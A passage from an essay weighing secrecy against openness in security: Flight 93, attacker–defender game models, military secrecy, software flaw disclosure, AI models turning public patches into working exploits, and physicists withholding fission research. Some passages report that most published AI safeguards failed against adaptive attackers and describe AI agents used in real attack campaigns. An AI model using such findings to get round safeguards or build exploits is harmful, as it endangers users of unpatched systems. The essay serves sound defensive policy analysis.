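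A dispatcher had also warned the pilots that two aircraft had hit the World Trade Center, and told them to beware of anyone trying to enter the cockpit. According to CBS News, the puzzled pilots asked for confirmation, and the hijackers attacked two minutes later. The passengers, who heard much the same news, had about half an hour to work out what it meant for them.

### Drexler's lesson from Flight 93

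Three months after the September 11 attacks, Drexler (2001) drew six lessons from them in *Nanotechnology*, an appeal to the Foresight Institute's members. One was that the attacks had "validated" openness as the safest strategy. Passengers had taken less than two hours to solve the problem of airliners hitting buildings, he wrote, and had done it "open source style" by sharing information, planning together and acting without pay. He wanted a defence against the abuse of nanotechnology to work similarly, with many people responding as an immune system does.

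Drexler called the new ban on sharp objects in aircraft cabins "laughable" because anyone could break a pair of glasses and use the pieces. He was right that an attacker can read a public list of banned objects and bring something else. But a broken lens is a worse weapon than a knife, so the ban may still have helped a little. The change in passengers' expectations probably mattered much more, since a small blade is of limited use against a planeload of people who believe they will die unless they fight.

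In an essay for Boston Review, Elaine Scarry contrasted Flight 93 with the plane that hit the Pentagon, which the armed forces failed to stop although it had lost radio contact nearly an hour earlier. She saw the Pentagon attack as a failure of centralised defence and Flight 93 as a success for ordinary citizens. But there were ordinary citizens on all four planes, and those on Flight 93 had more time and better information. Passengers on Flight 175 also telephoned their families, but theirs was only the second plane to crash, so there was hardly any pattern for anyone to report.

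Stephen Flynn, a former Coast Guard officer, cited Flight 93 in testimony to Congress as a reason to tell the public more about threats. The Federation of American Scientists, which usually favours open government, noted in *A Different View of Homeland Security Information* that he had not explained when revealing a weakness makes people safer and when it makes them less safe.

Flight 93 doesn't settle that question. It is much better evidence for openness about attacks than for openness about weapon designs, because the passengers needed to know what the hijackers intended, and nobody had to publish anything dangerous to tell them. The passengers also succeeded only after the tactic had worked three times, and they died. Defenders couldn't learn from earlier attacks in this way if the first attack were a replicator that destroyed the biosphere.

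The passengers could also act with what they had on the plane, whereas Drexler, in his own appeal, expected methods of preventing nanotechnology abuse to take "years, even decades" to develop.

### Four kinds of defence

The hijackers' plan relied on surprise, and it stopped working once people understood it. Some defences have the same weakness, but others do not. It depends on what makes them work:

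- Surprise: a hidden camera catches only thieves who don't know where it is. Once they know, they can avoid it.
- Strength: a good vault door keeps out thieves even if they have its plans.
- Randomness: a guard can choose each night's route by rolling dice. Thieves may know the odds, as long as they don't know that night's roll.
- Deterrence: a threat to retaliate works only if the attacker knows about it and believes it.

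Kerckhoffs's principle is to rely on strength and keep only the key secret. Kantrowitz's missile decoys rely partly on surprise, because an attacker has to hide what a particular decoy looks like. Many defences combine approaches. For example, a visible camera deters some thieves, and a hidden one may catch those who come anyway.

A strong defence protects only against the attacks its designers had in mind. After 2001, airlines fitted reinforced cockpit doors, which keep hijackers out even though hijackers know about them. In 2015, a Germanwings co-pilot used such a door to lock out his captain, then crashed the plane, killing all 150 people on board.

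A defender can sometimes improve a system so that it no longer depends on surprise. *Is this Paper Dangerous?* (Shapiro and Siegel 2010) describes a study by Lawrence Wein and Manas Baveja of the fingerprint checks that the United States used to identify known terrorists at its borders. They found that a terrorist could exploit the original system by making his fingerprints harder to read. They proposed requiring people with poor prints to present more fingers, which would improve the system's performance even if terrorists knew exactly how it worked. The government began to adopt a version of this proposal. The study relied on published data about fingerprint readers, which could also have helped a terrorist before the system was fixed.

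### One guard and two targets

To see how randomness works, suppose that a defender has one guard and two targets, worth 10 and 5 to both sides. An attack on the guarded target fails, and an attack on the other succeeds. If the attacker knows that the guard always protects the first target, he attacks the second, and the defender loses 5. If the guard always protected the second, the defender would lose 10.

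Now suppose that the defender chooses at random each morning and guards the first target with probability p. An attack on the first target will cost the defender 10(1 − p) on average, and an attack on the second will cost 5p. The attacker will choose whichever is larger, so the defender should make them equal:

10(1 − p) = 5p, which gives p = 2/3

The average loss is then 10/3, or about 3.3, whichever target the attacker chooses. The defender needs to keep only the day's draw secret and can publish the odds, because knowing them does not help the attacker.

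An attacker who learns the draw every day can always attack the unguarded target. The average loss is then (2/3 × 5) + (1/3 × 10), or about 6.7, which is worse than the loss of 5 with a guard who never moves. Random guarding is better than a fixed guard only if the draw leaks less than half the time. A draw is easier to protect than most secrets because the defender can make it at the last moment and tell only the guard, and it is useless to an attacker by the next day.

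Publishing the odds can even prevent an attack. Suppose each attack costs the attacker 4. Against a guard who always protects the first target, he can attack the second and make a net gain of 5 − 4 = 1. Against the random guard, he can expect to take only 3.3, which is less than the attack costs, so he should not attack. But if he doesn't know the odds and thinks the second target is always unprotected, he will attack it and succeed two times out of three.

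Other secrets can still be useful. If the attacker wrongly believes the two targets are equally valuable, he may attack each half the time. A defender who knows this can keep the guard at the first target and lose only 2.5 on average. Shapiro and Siegel explain that officials often oppose releasing information because an attacker who misjudges the targets will choose badly. They think this reasoning is too narrow, partly because governments do not know all their own weaknesses either.

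### When a defender should announce its defences

*Choosing What to Protect* (Bier, 2005) summarises a more general model, in which a defender divides money among several targets without knowing which of them the attacker values most. The attacker sees the defences and then chooses a target. Bier concludes that the defender should generally prefer to let the attacker see the defences. The defender can still choose the same defences it would have chosen in secret, so it can do no worse. It may do better by steering the attacker towards a less damaging target or deterring the attack.

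This result differs from the guard example because the defender in Bier's model can divide its protection as finely as it likes. If the defender could put two-thirds of a guard at one target and one-third at the other, and each fraction stopped that share of attacks, the average loss would again be 3.3 and there would be no draw to hide. Bier makes the same point about air marshals, the armed officers who travel on some flights. Nobody can put a fraction of a marshal on every flight, so it makes sense to hide which flights have one. If every flight had a marshal, visible weapons might deter hijackers better.

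Bier gives other exceptions. Computer intruders often don't know which machine holds the files they want, so a defender can set up a honeypot, a worthless machine that looks valuable. Attackers may also learn what is valuable by watching what the defender protects, so the defender may want to hide its defences or guard something worthless. Some hackers prefer well-defended systems because they take pride in breaking into them. A defender who has protected the wrong things may also be wise to keep that secret.

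Announcing a defence can move the attack elsewhere. Bier imagines a technology that makes buildings invulnerable but is affordable only for those with more than 100 storeys. If terrorists respond by attacking buildings with 99, the owners of the tallest towers are safer but the public hardly benefits. Similarly, if two AI companies have equally dangerous models and one advertises excellent security, thieves may steal the other company's weights.

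The location of a defence can reveal a weakness. Suppose a government discovers a hidden crack in one of its dams. Sending extra guards there makes an attack on that dam less likely to succeed, but attackers may notice the guards and guess the reason. Powell (2007), in *Allocating Defensive Resources with Private Information about Vulnerability*, modelled this dilemma and found that the defender should generally ignore its private knowledge and allocate guards as if the dam were sound, provided extra protection does no more good at the weak site than elsewhere. If the weak site is easier to improve, strengthening it may be worth the risk of attracting attention, as is probably the case for a crack that engineers can repair cheaply.

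In Powell's model, the defender can let everyone see where its guards are, because it hides only the weakness that might have led it to place them elsewhere. But it has to leave that weakness without extra protection, perhaps for years, and hope that nobody else finds it. If an insider reveals a crack in a dam, for example, the dam has neither secrecy nor extra guards to protect it.

### Silence and lies

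A defender can also refuse to say what it is doing, or lie about it. *Secrecy and Deception at Equilibrium, with Applications to Anti-Terrorism Resource Allocation* (Zhuang and Bier, 2011) compares these choices with telling the truth. The defender has no reason to hide anything if the attacker knows everything relevant about it except its latest decision, and if telling the truth costs no more than the alternatives. Secrecy or deception can be better when the attacker is unsure how strong the defender is or how valuable its target is.

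*Modeling secrecy and deception in a multiple-period attacker–defender signaling game* (Zhuang, Bier and Alagoz, 2010) extended the model to repeated attacks. In one example, the attacker thinks there is a 90% chance that the defender is weak, and a successful attack is worth 20 to him. His chance of success is one in three against a weak defender's patrols and one in five against a strong defender's, so his expected gain is about 6.7 in the first case and 4 in the second. The defender incurs a small penalty for secrecy.

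If an attack costs 2, the attacker attacks both kinds of defender whatever they tell him, so neither has any reason to be secretive. If it costs 8, he attacks neither. Secrecy matters only between these extremes. At a cost of 4, a strong defender stays silent in the first period to show that it is strong, which prevents an attack in the second period. A weak defender doesn't copy this silence, because the attacker would still attack if there were any real chance that the silent defender was weak.

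When an attack costs 6, a weak defender has a reason to imitate a strong one. In the solution, the weak defender stays silent a third of the time. Three out of four silent defenders are then weak, so the attacker can expect to gain (0.75 × 6.7) + (0.25 × 4), or about 6, which equals the cost of the attack. He has no reason to prefer either attacking or staying at home, and in the solution he attacks silent defenders 85% of the time.

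Lying could also deter an attack. In another version, patrols were expensive for one kind of defender, so it built fixed defences and claimed to be patrolling. The lie could work for one period, but it was no longer useful once the attacker saw the real defences. If he never saw them, it could work in both periods.

A real terrorist is unlikely to interpret silence so precisely. He might take it as a sign of weakness, or not notice it at all. These models are useful for identifying the conditions that make secrecy worthwhile, but not for estimating how often those conditions occur. They also deal with where defenders put their resources, which defenders can often change within days or weeks, so a leaked patrol plan does far less lasting harm than a leaked design for a replicator.

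### What states reveal about their weapons

Governments have to decide whether to reveal their military strengths. Revealing them can deter attackers, but some weapons and intelligence methods work less well once others know about them. Green and Long (2017), in *Invisible Doomsday Machines*, introduce this problem with the film *Dr. Strangelove*, in which the Soviet Union builds a machine that will destroy all life on Earth if anyone attacks the country with nuclear weapons. The machine deters nobody because the Soviet government has not yet told anyone about it. Unlike those real weapons and methods, it would have worked just as well if everyone had known about it.

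A secret method of finding submarines may stop being useful once an enemy learns that it exists, whereas a new tank remains useful. In the 1960s the United States was very good at tracking the Soviet submarines that carried nuclear missiles. It kept this quiet because the Soviet Union could respond by making the submarines harder to hear. A spy ring gave the secret away, the Soviets took countermeasures, and the Americans needed years to recover some of their tracking ability.

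An enemy cannot fear an ability it doesn't know about. A government could keep its method secret and announce only that it can find submarines, but the enemy may think it is bluffing. If the government proves its claim, it may also show the enemy how to respond.

Green and Long think a government deciding whether to reveal an ability should consider how easily it could replace that ability and how easily the enemy could counter it. In a later article, *Conceal or Reveal?*, they argue that states are more likely to reveal abilities that can be duplicated, and those that an adversary may be unable to counter.

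In the early 1980s, according to East German intelligence sources, the United States developed CANOPY WING, a way to interfere with Soviet military command systems. Secrecy made sense because it would have been very valuable in a war, and the Soviets could probably have fixed the weaknesses it exploited if they had learned of them. By contrast, after the Soviet Union shot down a Korean airliner in 1983, the Reagan administration released intercepted Soviet radio messages to show that Moscow was lying about the incident. Disclosure risked less in this case because the ability to intercept such messages was useful but not unique, and changing the Soviet system would have been expensive.

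These cases fit the theory well, but some of the best-kept secrets may not fit it. The account of CANOPY WING also depends on what a foreign intelligence service believed.

Governments can sometimes reveal what a weapon does and hide how it works. In the 1980s the United States let the Soviet Union learn that its stealth aircraft were hard to detect on radar, while apparently feeding it false technical information. By 1988 the CIA had seen no evidence of a Soviet system that could counter the aircraft. *Article Review 145* (Holmes, 2020) recommends this approach and suggests that a navy could show it can hit distant ships while hiding the missile's technical details. But outsiders cannot easily judge how good a weapon is if they see only what its owner chooses to show.

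Secrecy can also make a weapon less effective for its owner. Holmes points out that crews may use a very secret weapon badly if they have never practised with it under realistic conditions. Green and Long describe classified war games in which many players lack clearance for the most secret programmes. Organisers tell them only that the weapons exist and will work, which one participant called "magic pixie dust". Officials who know so little about a weapon cannot plan properly for its use. A secret defence against dangerous AI or replicators could have the same problem, especially if many organisations had to use it together in an emergency.

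### Attackers who adapt

Secret defences often become less secret with use, because an attacker can test a defence, see what happens and try something else. Testing may be risky at an airport, where a terrorist who fails may go to prison, but it can be very easy on a computer. If a defence stops 99% of attempts and the attempts are independent, an attacker who can try 300 times has about a 95% chance of getting through at least once. Limiting the number of attempts may then help more than hiding how the defence works.

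Attackers who expect a defence are a serious problem for AI. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues tested published model safeguards in *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), and most failed against attackers who adapted to them.

Such failures do not show that publication was a mistake, because an attacker might have found the same weaknesses in a secret safeguard by testing it, and its owner might have gone on trusting it. A safeguard that has stopped only attackers who knew nothing about it has not been tested very hard. A developer who wants to keep a safeguard secret can still ask a trusted team that knows the details to break it. If the team fails, secrecy is an extra protection. If it succeeds, the developer knows that the safeguard depends on surprise and needs a replacement ready.

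Attackers can also switch methods. In December 2001 Richard Reid tried to blow up an airliner with explosives hidden in his shoes. He did not need to enter the cockpit or control the passengers for half an hour, so their new willingness to resist hijackers was less of an obstacle. Passengers and crew overpowered him anyway, after he had trouble lighting the fuse.

Drexler's active shields would have to work even against someone who had studied them, because an attacker might test small replicators against them before releasing a dangerous one. Their designers could still randomise some details, such as which places the sensors search most closely each day, as long as the shields would still work if one day's pattern leaked.

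## When publication helps defenders more than attackers

Whether publication helps attackers or defenders more depends on what each side already knows and what it could do with the new information. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) sets out a framework for judging this. The framework covers only deliberate misuse and leaves out the general benefits of open science, such as economic growth and public oversight of laboratories, so a paper that helps attackers more than defenders could still be worth publishing.

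### What attackers gain

Publication gives attackers little if they would have discovered the knowledge themselves or got it from other attackers anyway. Shevlane and Dafoe warn against judging this by the most capable attacker. A hostile state may employ scientists who could repeat the work, but many other people who would misuse the results could not do the research themselves.

Attackers must also be able to use what they read. Some papers contain everything an attack requires, while others are useless without a lot of money and expertise. Publication therefore helps people most when they are in a "Goldilocks zone", capable enough to apply the knowledge but not to discover it.

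Who benefits from publication depends on what the researcher releases. With an AI model, the scientific insight matters most to skilled groups that had nearly worked it out already. The code helps less skilled people, because experts could write their own from the paper. The weights help anyone who can't afford to train the model.

Shevlane and Dafoe think researchers should ask what decision they would want the whole field to make, and ignore the argument, which researchers often make, that their own paper does no harm because somebody else will soon publish the same result. Otherwise ten laboratories may each publish something dangerous because the other nine are about to. This is good advice for a field small enough to agree on a rule. When there is no hope of agreement, a researcher who alone stays silent may delay attackers by only a few weeks and deprive defenders of a warning.

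### What defenders gain

Defenders may also know of a result before anyone publishes it. Shevlane and Dafoe point out that companies such as Facebook employ many AI researchers, who are more likely than most attackers to discover it independently. A warning is valuable if a system has many hidden weaknesses, but adds little if there is only one obvious way to misuse the system.

If the knowledge is new to defenders, its value depends on how many more people will work on a solution, whether a good one exists, and how easily it can reach everybody who needs it. Technologies differ greatly in the last two respects. In 2003 the computer scientist Matt Blaze showed how someone with the key to one door in a large building could work out the master key to every door, and locksmiths called him irresponsible. The only complete remedy he knew was to stop using master keys, which would be inconvenient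 and would mean changing the locks building by building. By contrast, the maker of a program with a similar flaw could have sent every customer a fix over the internet.

### How good the defence has to be

A simple model shows how these factors combine. Let a be the chance of a capable attack in a given month, and d the share of attacks that the defences stop. If each successful attack does one unit of harm, the expected harm is

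a(1 − d)

Suppose a is 0.2 and d is 0.3 before publication, so the expected harm is 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14. Publication then raises a to 0.5. If it also raises d to 0.9, the expected harm falls to 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05. If d reaches only 0.4, the expected harm more than doubles, to 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30. The defences would have to stop 72% of attacks to keep it at 0.14.

The numbers are invented, and they leave out the time a defence takes to arrive. Suppose attackers can use the knowledge immediately, but d stays at 0.3 for m months before rising to 0.9. With publication, the expected harm is then 0.35 a month during the wait and 0.05 a month afterwards, or 0.35m + 0.05(12 − m) over a year. With secrecy, the year's total is 12 × 0.14 = 1.68. Publication does less harm only if the defence arrives within about three and a half months.

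A researcher can improve on both options by telling the defenders first, so that they do most of their waiting before attackers learn anything.

### Three ways to handle a software flaw

Software is the best place to test these ideas, because people report thousands of flaws every year and security companies record attacks on them. Someone who finds a flaw has three main choices:

- Full disclosure: publish it immediately, whether or not a repair exists.
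- Coordinated disclosure: tell the software's maker privately, and publish after the maker has had time to prepare a repair, called a patch. Many people call this "responsible disclosure".
- Non-disclosure: keep it secret, perhaps to use it or sell it.

Coordinated disclosure works only if the maker acts on the warning, and the company that Anderson's team warned did not. Supporters of full disclosure want to pressure such companies, and there is evidence that pressure works. In a 2010 study of vendors' patching records, Ashish Arora and three colleagues found that disclosure made a vendor nearly two and a half times as likely to release a patch at any given moment. A private warning with a firm publication date may have some of the same effect without immediately exposing users.

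### Attacks before and after disclosure

Attackers sometimes find a flaw first and use it in secret. Bilge and Dumitras (2013), in *Investigating Zero-Day Attacks*, looked for such cases in records from 11 million Windows computers that ran Symantec's security software. They listed malicious files known to exploit particular flaws, then checked when each file first appeared on a computer. If a file appeared before the flaw became public, somebody had been exploiting the flaw in secret.

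The study found 18 flaws that attackers had exploited before disclosure, including 11 that nobody had previously linked to secret attacks. The attacks went on for 312 days on average before disclosure, and the longest lasted 30 months. For 15 of the flaws, the attacks affected fewer than 1,000 of the 11 million computers studied. After disclosure, the number of different malicious files that exploited a flaw rose by a factor of up to 100,000.

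This is strong evidence that attackers read disclosures, but not that disclosure did more harm than good. Bilge and Dumitras counted versions of malicious files, not victims. Victims of the secret attacks had almost no defence, whereas many of the later attacks must have reached computers that already had the patch. The study could also find only secret flaws that somebody eventually disclosed.

A fairer test compares flaws that became public in different ways. Mitra and Ransbotham (2015), in *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks*, did this with 2.4 billion security alerts from 960 firms. Attacks started sooner and reached more of the firms after full disclosure than after limited disclosure, but they also ended sooner, and the total number of attacks was about the same. They explained in LSE Business Review that attackers move on when an attack stops working,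 so the earlier end suggests that defenders had protected themselves faster.

In the model, full disclosure raised both a and d sooner. But the alerts recorded attempts, and an attempt in the first week is more likely to succeed than one made after most firms have installed the patch. The same number of attempts could therefore have done more damage under full disclosure. Mitra and Ransbotham also found that full disclosure had a larger effect when people were reporting many flaws at once, perhaps because attackers took advantage of overworked defenders.

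In one form of limited disclosure, security companies buy details of flaws from researchers and use them to protect their customers before the details become public. Ransbotham, Mitra and Ramsey, in *Are Markets for Vulnerabilities Effective?*, analysed two years of alerts and found that flaws sold this way led to fewer attempted attacks, and that those attacks spread less widely. Leaks from these programmes evidently did not cancel out the benefit.

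### How long secret flaws last

Governments sometimes keep software flaws secret so that they can spy on or attack other people's computers. This leaves their own citizens exposed if someone else finds the same flaw. Until 2017, the public debate had very little data on how often others find the same flaw.

*Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017), a report for the research organisation RAND, is based on an anonymous private group's records of more than 200 exploits (programs that take advantage of a flaw) from 2002 to 2016. On average, an exploit and its flaw lasted 6.9 years after the group found the flaw. A quarter lasted less than a year and a half, and another quarter more than nine and a half years.

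Outsiders found and disclosed less than 1% of the group's secret flaws in a typical 90-day period, about 6% in a typical year, and 40% over the whole 14 years. Someone who keeps 100 flaws secret for a year should therefore expect outsiders to disclose about six.

Ablon and Bogart suggested two explanations, both of which favour keeping flaws secret. Flaws may be so common, as in Anderson's imaginary program with a million of them, that repairing one makes little difference. Or they may be so hard to find that few people will ever find the same one. But even a small chance of rediscovery may be too great a risk if an attack would be severe.

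Ablon and Bogart could count only the rediscoveries that became public, so their data also leave out the ones that matter most. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* points out that critics of government secrecy worry about foreign agencies that find a flaw and tell nobody.

Secrets can also leak without anyone rediscovering them. Ezra and Zhang (2026) give the example of EternalBlue, an NSA exploit, in *The Exploit Was the Bottleneck*, an essay for the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. Microsoft patched the underlying flaw in March 2017, and the exploit leaked a month later. The WannaCry attack used it 59 days after the patch came out and disrupted 81 of England's 236 hospital trusts, where many computers still didn't have the patch.

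According to Help Net Security's *The effectiveness of vulnerability disclosure and exploit development*, more than 80% of the flaws that attackers exploited had a patch by the time they appeared in the public catalogue of flaws. For most of these, the difficulty was getting everyone to install the patch.

### When a patch shows attackers where to look

Under coordinated disclosure, a patch can reveal the flaw it fixes even if everyone involved is discreet, because attackers can compare the old version of the program with the new one. Arora, Nandkumar and Telang (2006), in *Does information security attack frequency increase with vulnerability disclosure?*, found that when a vendor patched a previously secret flaw, attacks on it jumped and then gradually declined.

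For a long time, users had some protection because writing an exploit was slow, skilled work. The professionals in the RAND study took a median of 22 days to write one after finding a flaw. AI has made this work much faster. Anthropic's *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* reports that Claude Mythos Preview studied 18 recent patches for the Firefox browser and built working exploits from eight of them without human help. It also studied 21 patches for the core of Windows, whose source code is not public, and in eight cases found a way to take full control of the computer.

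Mythos Preview was not available to the public, but weaker models that anyone can download can now carry out some of these attacks. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) gave GLM 5.3, an open-weight Chinese model, the fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet sent to users. The model had up to 48 hours to build a web page that would steal a file from anyone who visited it. It succeeded against all six versions of Firefox released between 17 September and 26 October 2026, for about $1,000 each. Its fastest attempt took 12 hours.

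The attacks were harder to arrange than these figures suggest. Ament and colleagues spent more than $100,000 on preparation and experiments, and similar spending on Google's Chrome browser produced no successful attack. GLM 5.3 also needed a second, unpublished flaw to attack the most recent versions of Firefox. Firefox's developers have since repaired that flaw, which should make the next attack harder. But another attacker would not have to repeat all the preparation, and later models will probably need less of it.

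Criminals are already using AI to exploit software flaws within days of disclosure. Ezra and Zhang describe how, on 31 August 2026, one person used a few hundred AI agents, running on a cheap open-weight model, to attack software that schools and offices use to manage printers. The agents wrote exploits for two flaws that had become public four days earlier, and broke into the first victim in under four hours. The campaign reached 395 organisations, about half of them schools, in 48 countries. In November, Laurente-Ticong (2026) reported in *Google Finds AI Tool Turning Security Patches Into Exploits* that Google had discovered a system designed to write exploits from patches.

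Ezra and Zhang cite figures from the security company Mandiant showing that the average time between the disclosure of a flaw and the first attack fell from 63 days in 2018–19 to 32 in 2021–22 and five in 2023. By 2025 it was minus seven days, meaning that the first attack came on average a week before disclosure. AI did not start this trend, since most of the fall happened before AI agents could do such work, when state hackers and criminal gangs were already finding flaws for themselves. A negative average is also a poor measure of how fast attackers can turn a patch into an attack, because it must include many attacks that began before the patch existed. The experiments with Firefox and Windows are much better evidence of what AI has changed.

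Even a rumour about a flaw can now be enough for AI to find it. Schneier (2026), in *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*, quotes the computer scientist Anil Madhavapeddy, whose AI agents found a flaw after he told them roughly what it concerned, well before the public patch was available. Open-source projects usually prepare repairs during an embargo, a short period in which only a few people know the details. An embargo now has to hide the flaw's existence as well, which is difficult when volunteers in several organisations have to work on the repair together.

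Ament and colleagues advise developers to keep a repair private until they can send it to users, and to send it faster. Firefox and Chrome already issue updates every week, but that still leaves enough time for an attacker who needs only two days. Open-source projects that follow this advice would be less open for only a few days. Keeping the repair secret permanently would be worse, because AI can also find flaws without a repair to guide it, and users would then be unprotected.

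### More flaws than people can fix

AI also increases the number of flaws that need repair. The number of newly published flaws had already risen by about a fifth in 2025, to 48,185, according to Critical Start's *Understanding and Defending Against Zero-Day Vulnerabilities*. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its new model, Mythos Preview, had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and browser. The company gave selected organisations early access so that they could repair their software, and donated $4 million to open-source security groups, according to Just Security's *Too Dangerous to Deploy*.

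Somebody still has to confirm each flaw, repair it without breaking anything else, and release the new version. AI can help with all this, but many open-source programs depend on a few volunteers who have to check its work. If reports arrive faster than the volunteers can handle them, discoverers who keep to the usual deadlines for coordinated disclosure will publish flaws that nobody has repaired. Mitra and Ransbotham's finding about busy periods suggests that attackers would benefit.

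Waiting longer to disclose a flaw gives others more time to find it. The low rate of rediscovery in the RAND study came from a time when people searched for flaws with varied skills and methods. Groups that run similar AI models on the same code may find the same flaws much more often. If so, a secret that would once have lasted for years might last only months, and the case for keeping flaws secret would be weaker than the 2017 figures imply.

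A patch may take a long time to reach the machines that need it. A RAND study of the cost of maintaining cyber weapons found that mobile phones received minor updates every 20 days on average, but industrial control systems only every 178 days. Just Security notes that schools, hospitals and utilities often rely on old systems that have no patches. Ezra and Zhang mention attacks in autumn 2026 on supermarket refrigeration controllers that no longer received updates and whose weaknesses had been public for months. Disclosure helps the owners of such equipment only if they can disconnect it, replace it or protect it in some other way.

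### Why AI research may need different rules

AI researchers borrowed much of their thinking about publication from software security. In February 2019 OpenAI delayed releasing the weights of its larger GPT-2 language models because it feared that people would use them to mass-produce fake news and reviews. It called the delay an experiment in "responsible disclosure", a term from software security. Critics of the delay also drew on that field. A team at the University of Washington built a fake news generator called Grover and released it, arguing that attackers could easily build their own and that defenders needed it to prepare. A student who had helped replicate GPT-2 objected that software researchers often wait only about a month before publishing a flaw, while OpenAI was waiting several months.

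Shevlane and Dafoe thought both sides relied too heavily on the comparison. A month may be long enough to patch a program, but there is no similar fix for people's tendency to believe a well-written lie. In one case they cite, criminals used AI to imitate a chief executive's voice on the telephone. They exploited people's habit of recognising each other by voice, which is too useful to give up.

Software that detects AI-generated material could help, but an attacker with a copy of the detector could publish only the articles that pass it. When Grover's developers used their detector to filter Grover's articles, those that got through were harder to detect. Detecting fake voices might also require monitoring everyone's calls, and the detector would sometimes flag real voices. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publication would do more harm than good to security in a significant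 fraction of AI cases, and that this would happen more often in AI than in software.

They argued from examples and did not measure how much harm any release had caused. Most of their examples involve AI that imitates people, where defence is unusually difficult. The comparison with software fits much better for an AI model that finds software flaws, because defenders can use the model to find and repair the same flaws. Just Security calls early access for defenders "uniquely effective" against hacking for this reason, and warns that other dangers may need different treatment. But the same weights can be useful for both hacking and impersonation, so a developer who publishes them cannot apply a different rule to each.

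### Technologies with no patch

Software studies measure the effects of disclosure under favourable conditions, because defenders can usually get a fix and copy it easily. In Mitra and Ransbotham's data, attacks ended sooner under full disclosure because defenders had a fix to install. If nobody can make a vaccine against a pathogen, or a shield that stops a replicator, publication might raise a from 0.2 to 0.5 and leave d at 0.3. The expected harm would then rise from 0.14 to 0.35 a month and stay there until someone found a defence.

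The figures on secrecy don't transfer either. How long a software flaw stays secret depends partly on how many people examine the program, and some flaws disappear by accident when programmers rewrite the code around them. A pathogen's genome or a working replicator design won't become obsolete that way. Rediscovery could be much slower than in software if it requires years of laboratory work, or much faster if AI can do most of that work. Better evidence on how long such knowledge stays secret has to come from fields where scientists tried to withhold what they knew.

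## Withholding dangerous research: nuclear physics and pathogens

Nuclear physicists tried and failed to keep their work on fission out of print in 1939, but American physicists succeeded a year later. Biologists have faced similar decisions since the 1970s, often after the dangerous work was finished.

Both groups were worried about information hazards, which *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) divides into several kinds. A data hazard comes from specific details, such as the genome of a deadly pathogen or the blueprint of a hydrogen bomb. An idea hazard can exist without those details, because someone with the right training may only have to hear that a fission bomb is possible to work out the details. An attention hazard can arise even when the information is already public. An attacker has many weapons to consider and can learn from a warning which one is worth the effort.

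Ideas are harder to hide than blueprints, which can stay in a safe for decades, because anyone who reads the same journals may come up with the same ideas.

### The least cautious decides

A result stays secret only if everyone who has it keeps quiet. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) shows why secrecy tends to fail even among people who care only about the common good. Each person may misjudge the value of publishing, and the result gets out if even one of them is too optimistic. The paper calls this problem the unilateralist's curse.

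For example, imagine that five laboratories make the same discovery and that publishing it would do more harm than good. If each has a 16% chance of wrongly deciding to publish, and their errors are independent, the chance that at least one will publish is

1 − (1 − 0.16)⁵ ≈ 58%

With 20 laboratories, the chance that at least one publishes is 97%. If five laboratories agreed to vote and accept the majority's decision, the chance of publication would fall to about 3%. Laboratories that cannot hold a vote can still allow for the unilateralist's curse. A researcher who is about to publish something dangerous should ask why nobody else has done so.

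Every government with hydrogen bombs had kept the mechanism secret, but a single American magazine, *The Progressive*, ended that secrecy by publishing it in 1979. The magazine's staff had pieced the mechanism together, and they believed that nuclear secrecy did more harm than helping another country get the bomb would.

Bostrom and colleagues admit that their remedy would also have stopped some people who were right. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, although most officials with access to them would presumably have voted against leaking them. Counting the views of outsiders whom the decision affects might address this problem. Voting also does little to correct a bias that all the voters share, and Kantrowitz admitted that scientists are strongly biased in favour of publication.

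### Szilard's campaign

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled the Nazis, thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, before anyone knew of a nucleus that could sustain one. He patented the idea and persuaded the British government to keep the patent secret. *Scientists with a secret* (Weart 1976) recounts that Szilard also proposed that physicists in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries share dangerous results only with each other. Leading British physicists thought his chain reaction unworkable and found scientific secrecy alien. Szilard predicted that many people would consider action premature until it was too late.

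The discovery of uranium fission became known in January 1939. A chain reaction was possible only if each splitting nucleus released enough neutrons to split at least one more. Szilard, by then in New York, asked Enrico Fermi of Columbia University to keep work on this question secret. Fermi answered, "Nuts!" In February Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot, who led a rival group in Paris, and promised to send a cable if the Americans agreed on any restrictions.

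By mid-March both groups had found that fission releases neutrons. Szilard and Edward Teller persuaded a reluctant Fermi to have the *Physical Review* hold back the Columbia papers, but the French group had just published in *Nature*. Fermi thought there was no secret left. Szilard disagreed, because nobody had yet published the number of neutrons per fission, which would determine whether a chain reaction could work.

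Szilard and his friends then quickly organised a pact. Authors would still send papers to journals, to prove who had made a discovery first, but the journals would delay printing them. Cooperating laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would receive private copies. Two leading British physicists promised support, a group in Washington agreed to withhold its papers, and Niels Bohr went along despite his doubts.

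Joliot called the proposal "very reasonable" but too late, and decided to publish. He believed in the international fellowship of scientists, and he and his colleagues did not expect everyone to keep a pact that seemed to come from two refugees at the edge of the Columbia group. If others published first, the French might lose the money they needed to develop nuclear power. They also expected private copies to reach Germany and the Soviet Union, and thought a bomb was many years away.

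An American news service made matters worse by wrongly reporting that the Washington group had already observed the French result, when the group had found a different and harmless effect. *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes* (Smyth, 1945), the official American account of the bomb project, instead attributes Joliot's refusal to a letter in the *Physical Review* submitted before all the Americans had joined the pact. In either case, one apparent breach was enough to make the agreement seem unreliable.

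On 22 April the French published an estimate of three to four neutrons per fission. The true figure is about 2.5, but the French estimate convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was a real possibility. Physicists in Germany wrote to two ministries, George Thomson decided to warn the British government, and both countries began official research. Weart found that only the Paris and Columbia groups were doing this kind of experiment at the time, so a pact between them could probably have delayed the news. It is much less clear that the delay would have lasted, since German physicists were capable of making the measurement themselves.

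### Why the physicists succeeded in 1940

After war broke out in September 1939, scientists in Britain, France and Germany stopped publishing on fission, but those in the United States continued. The American government would not impose censorship. At a meeting in April 1940, an admiral suggested that the physicists censor themselves.

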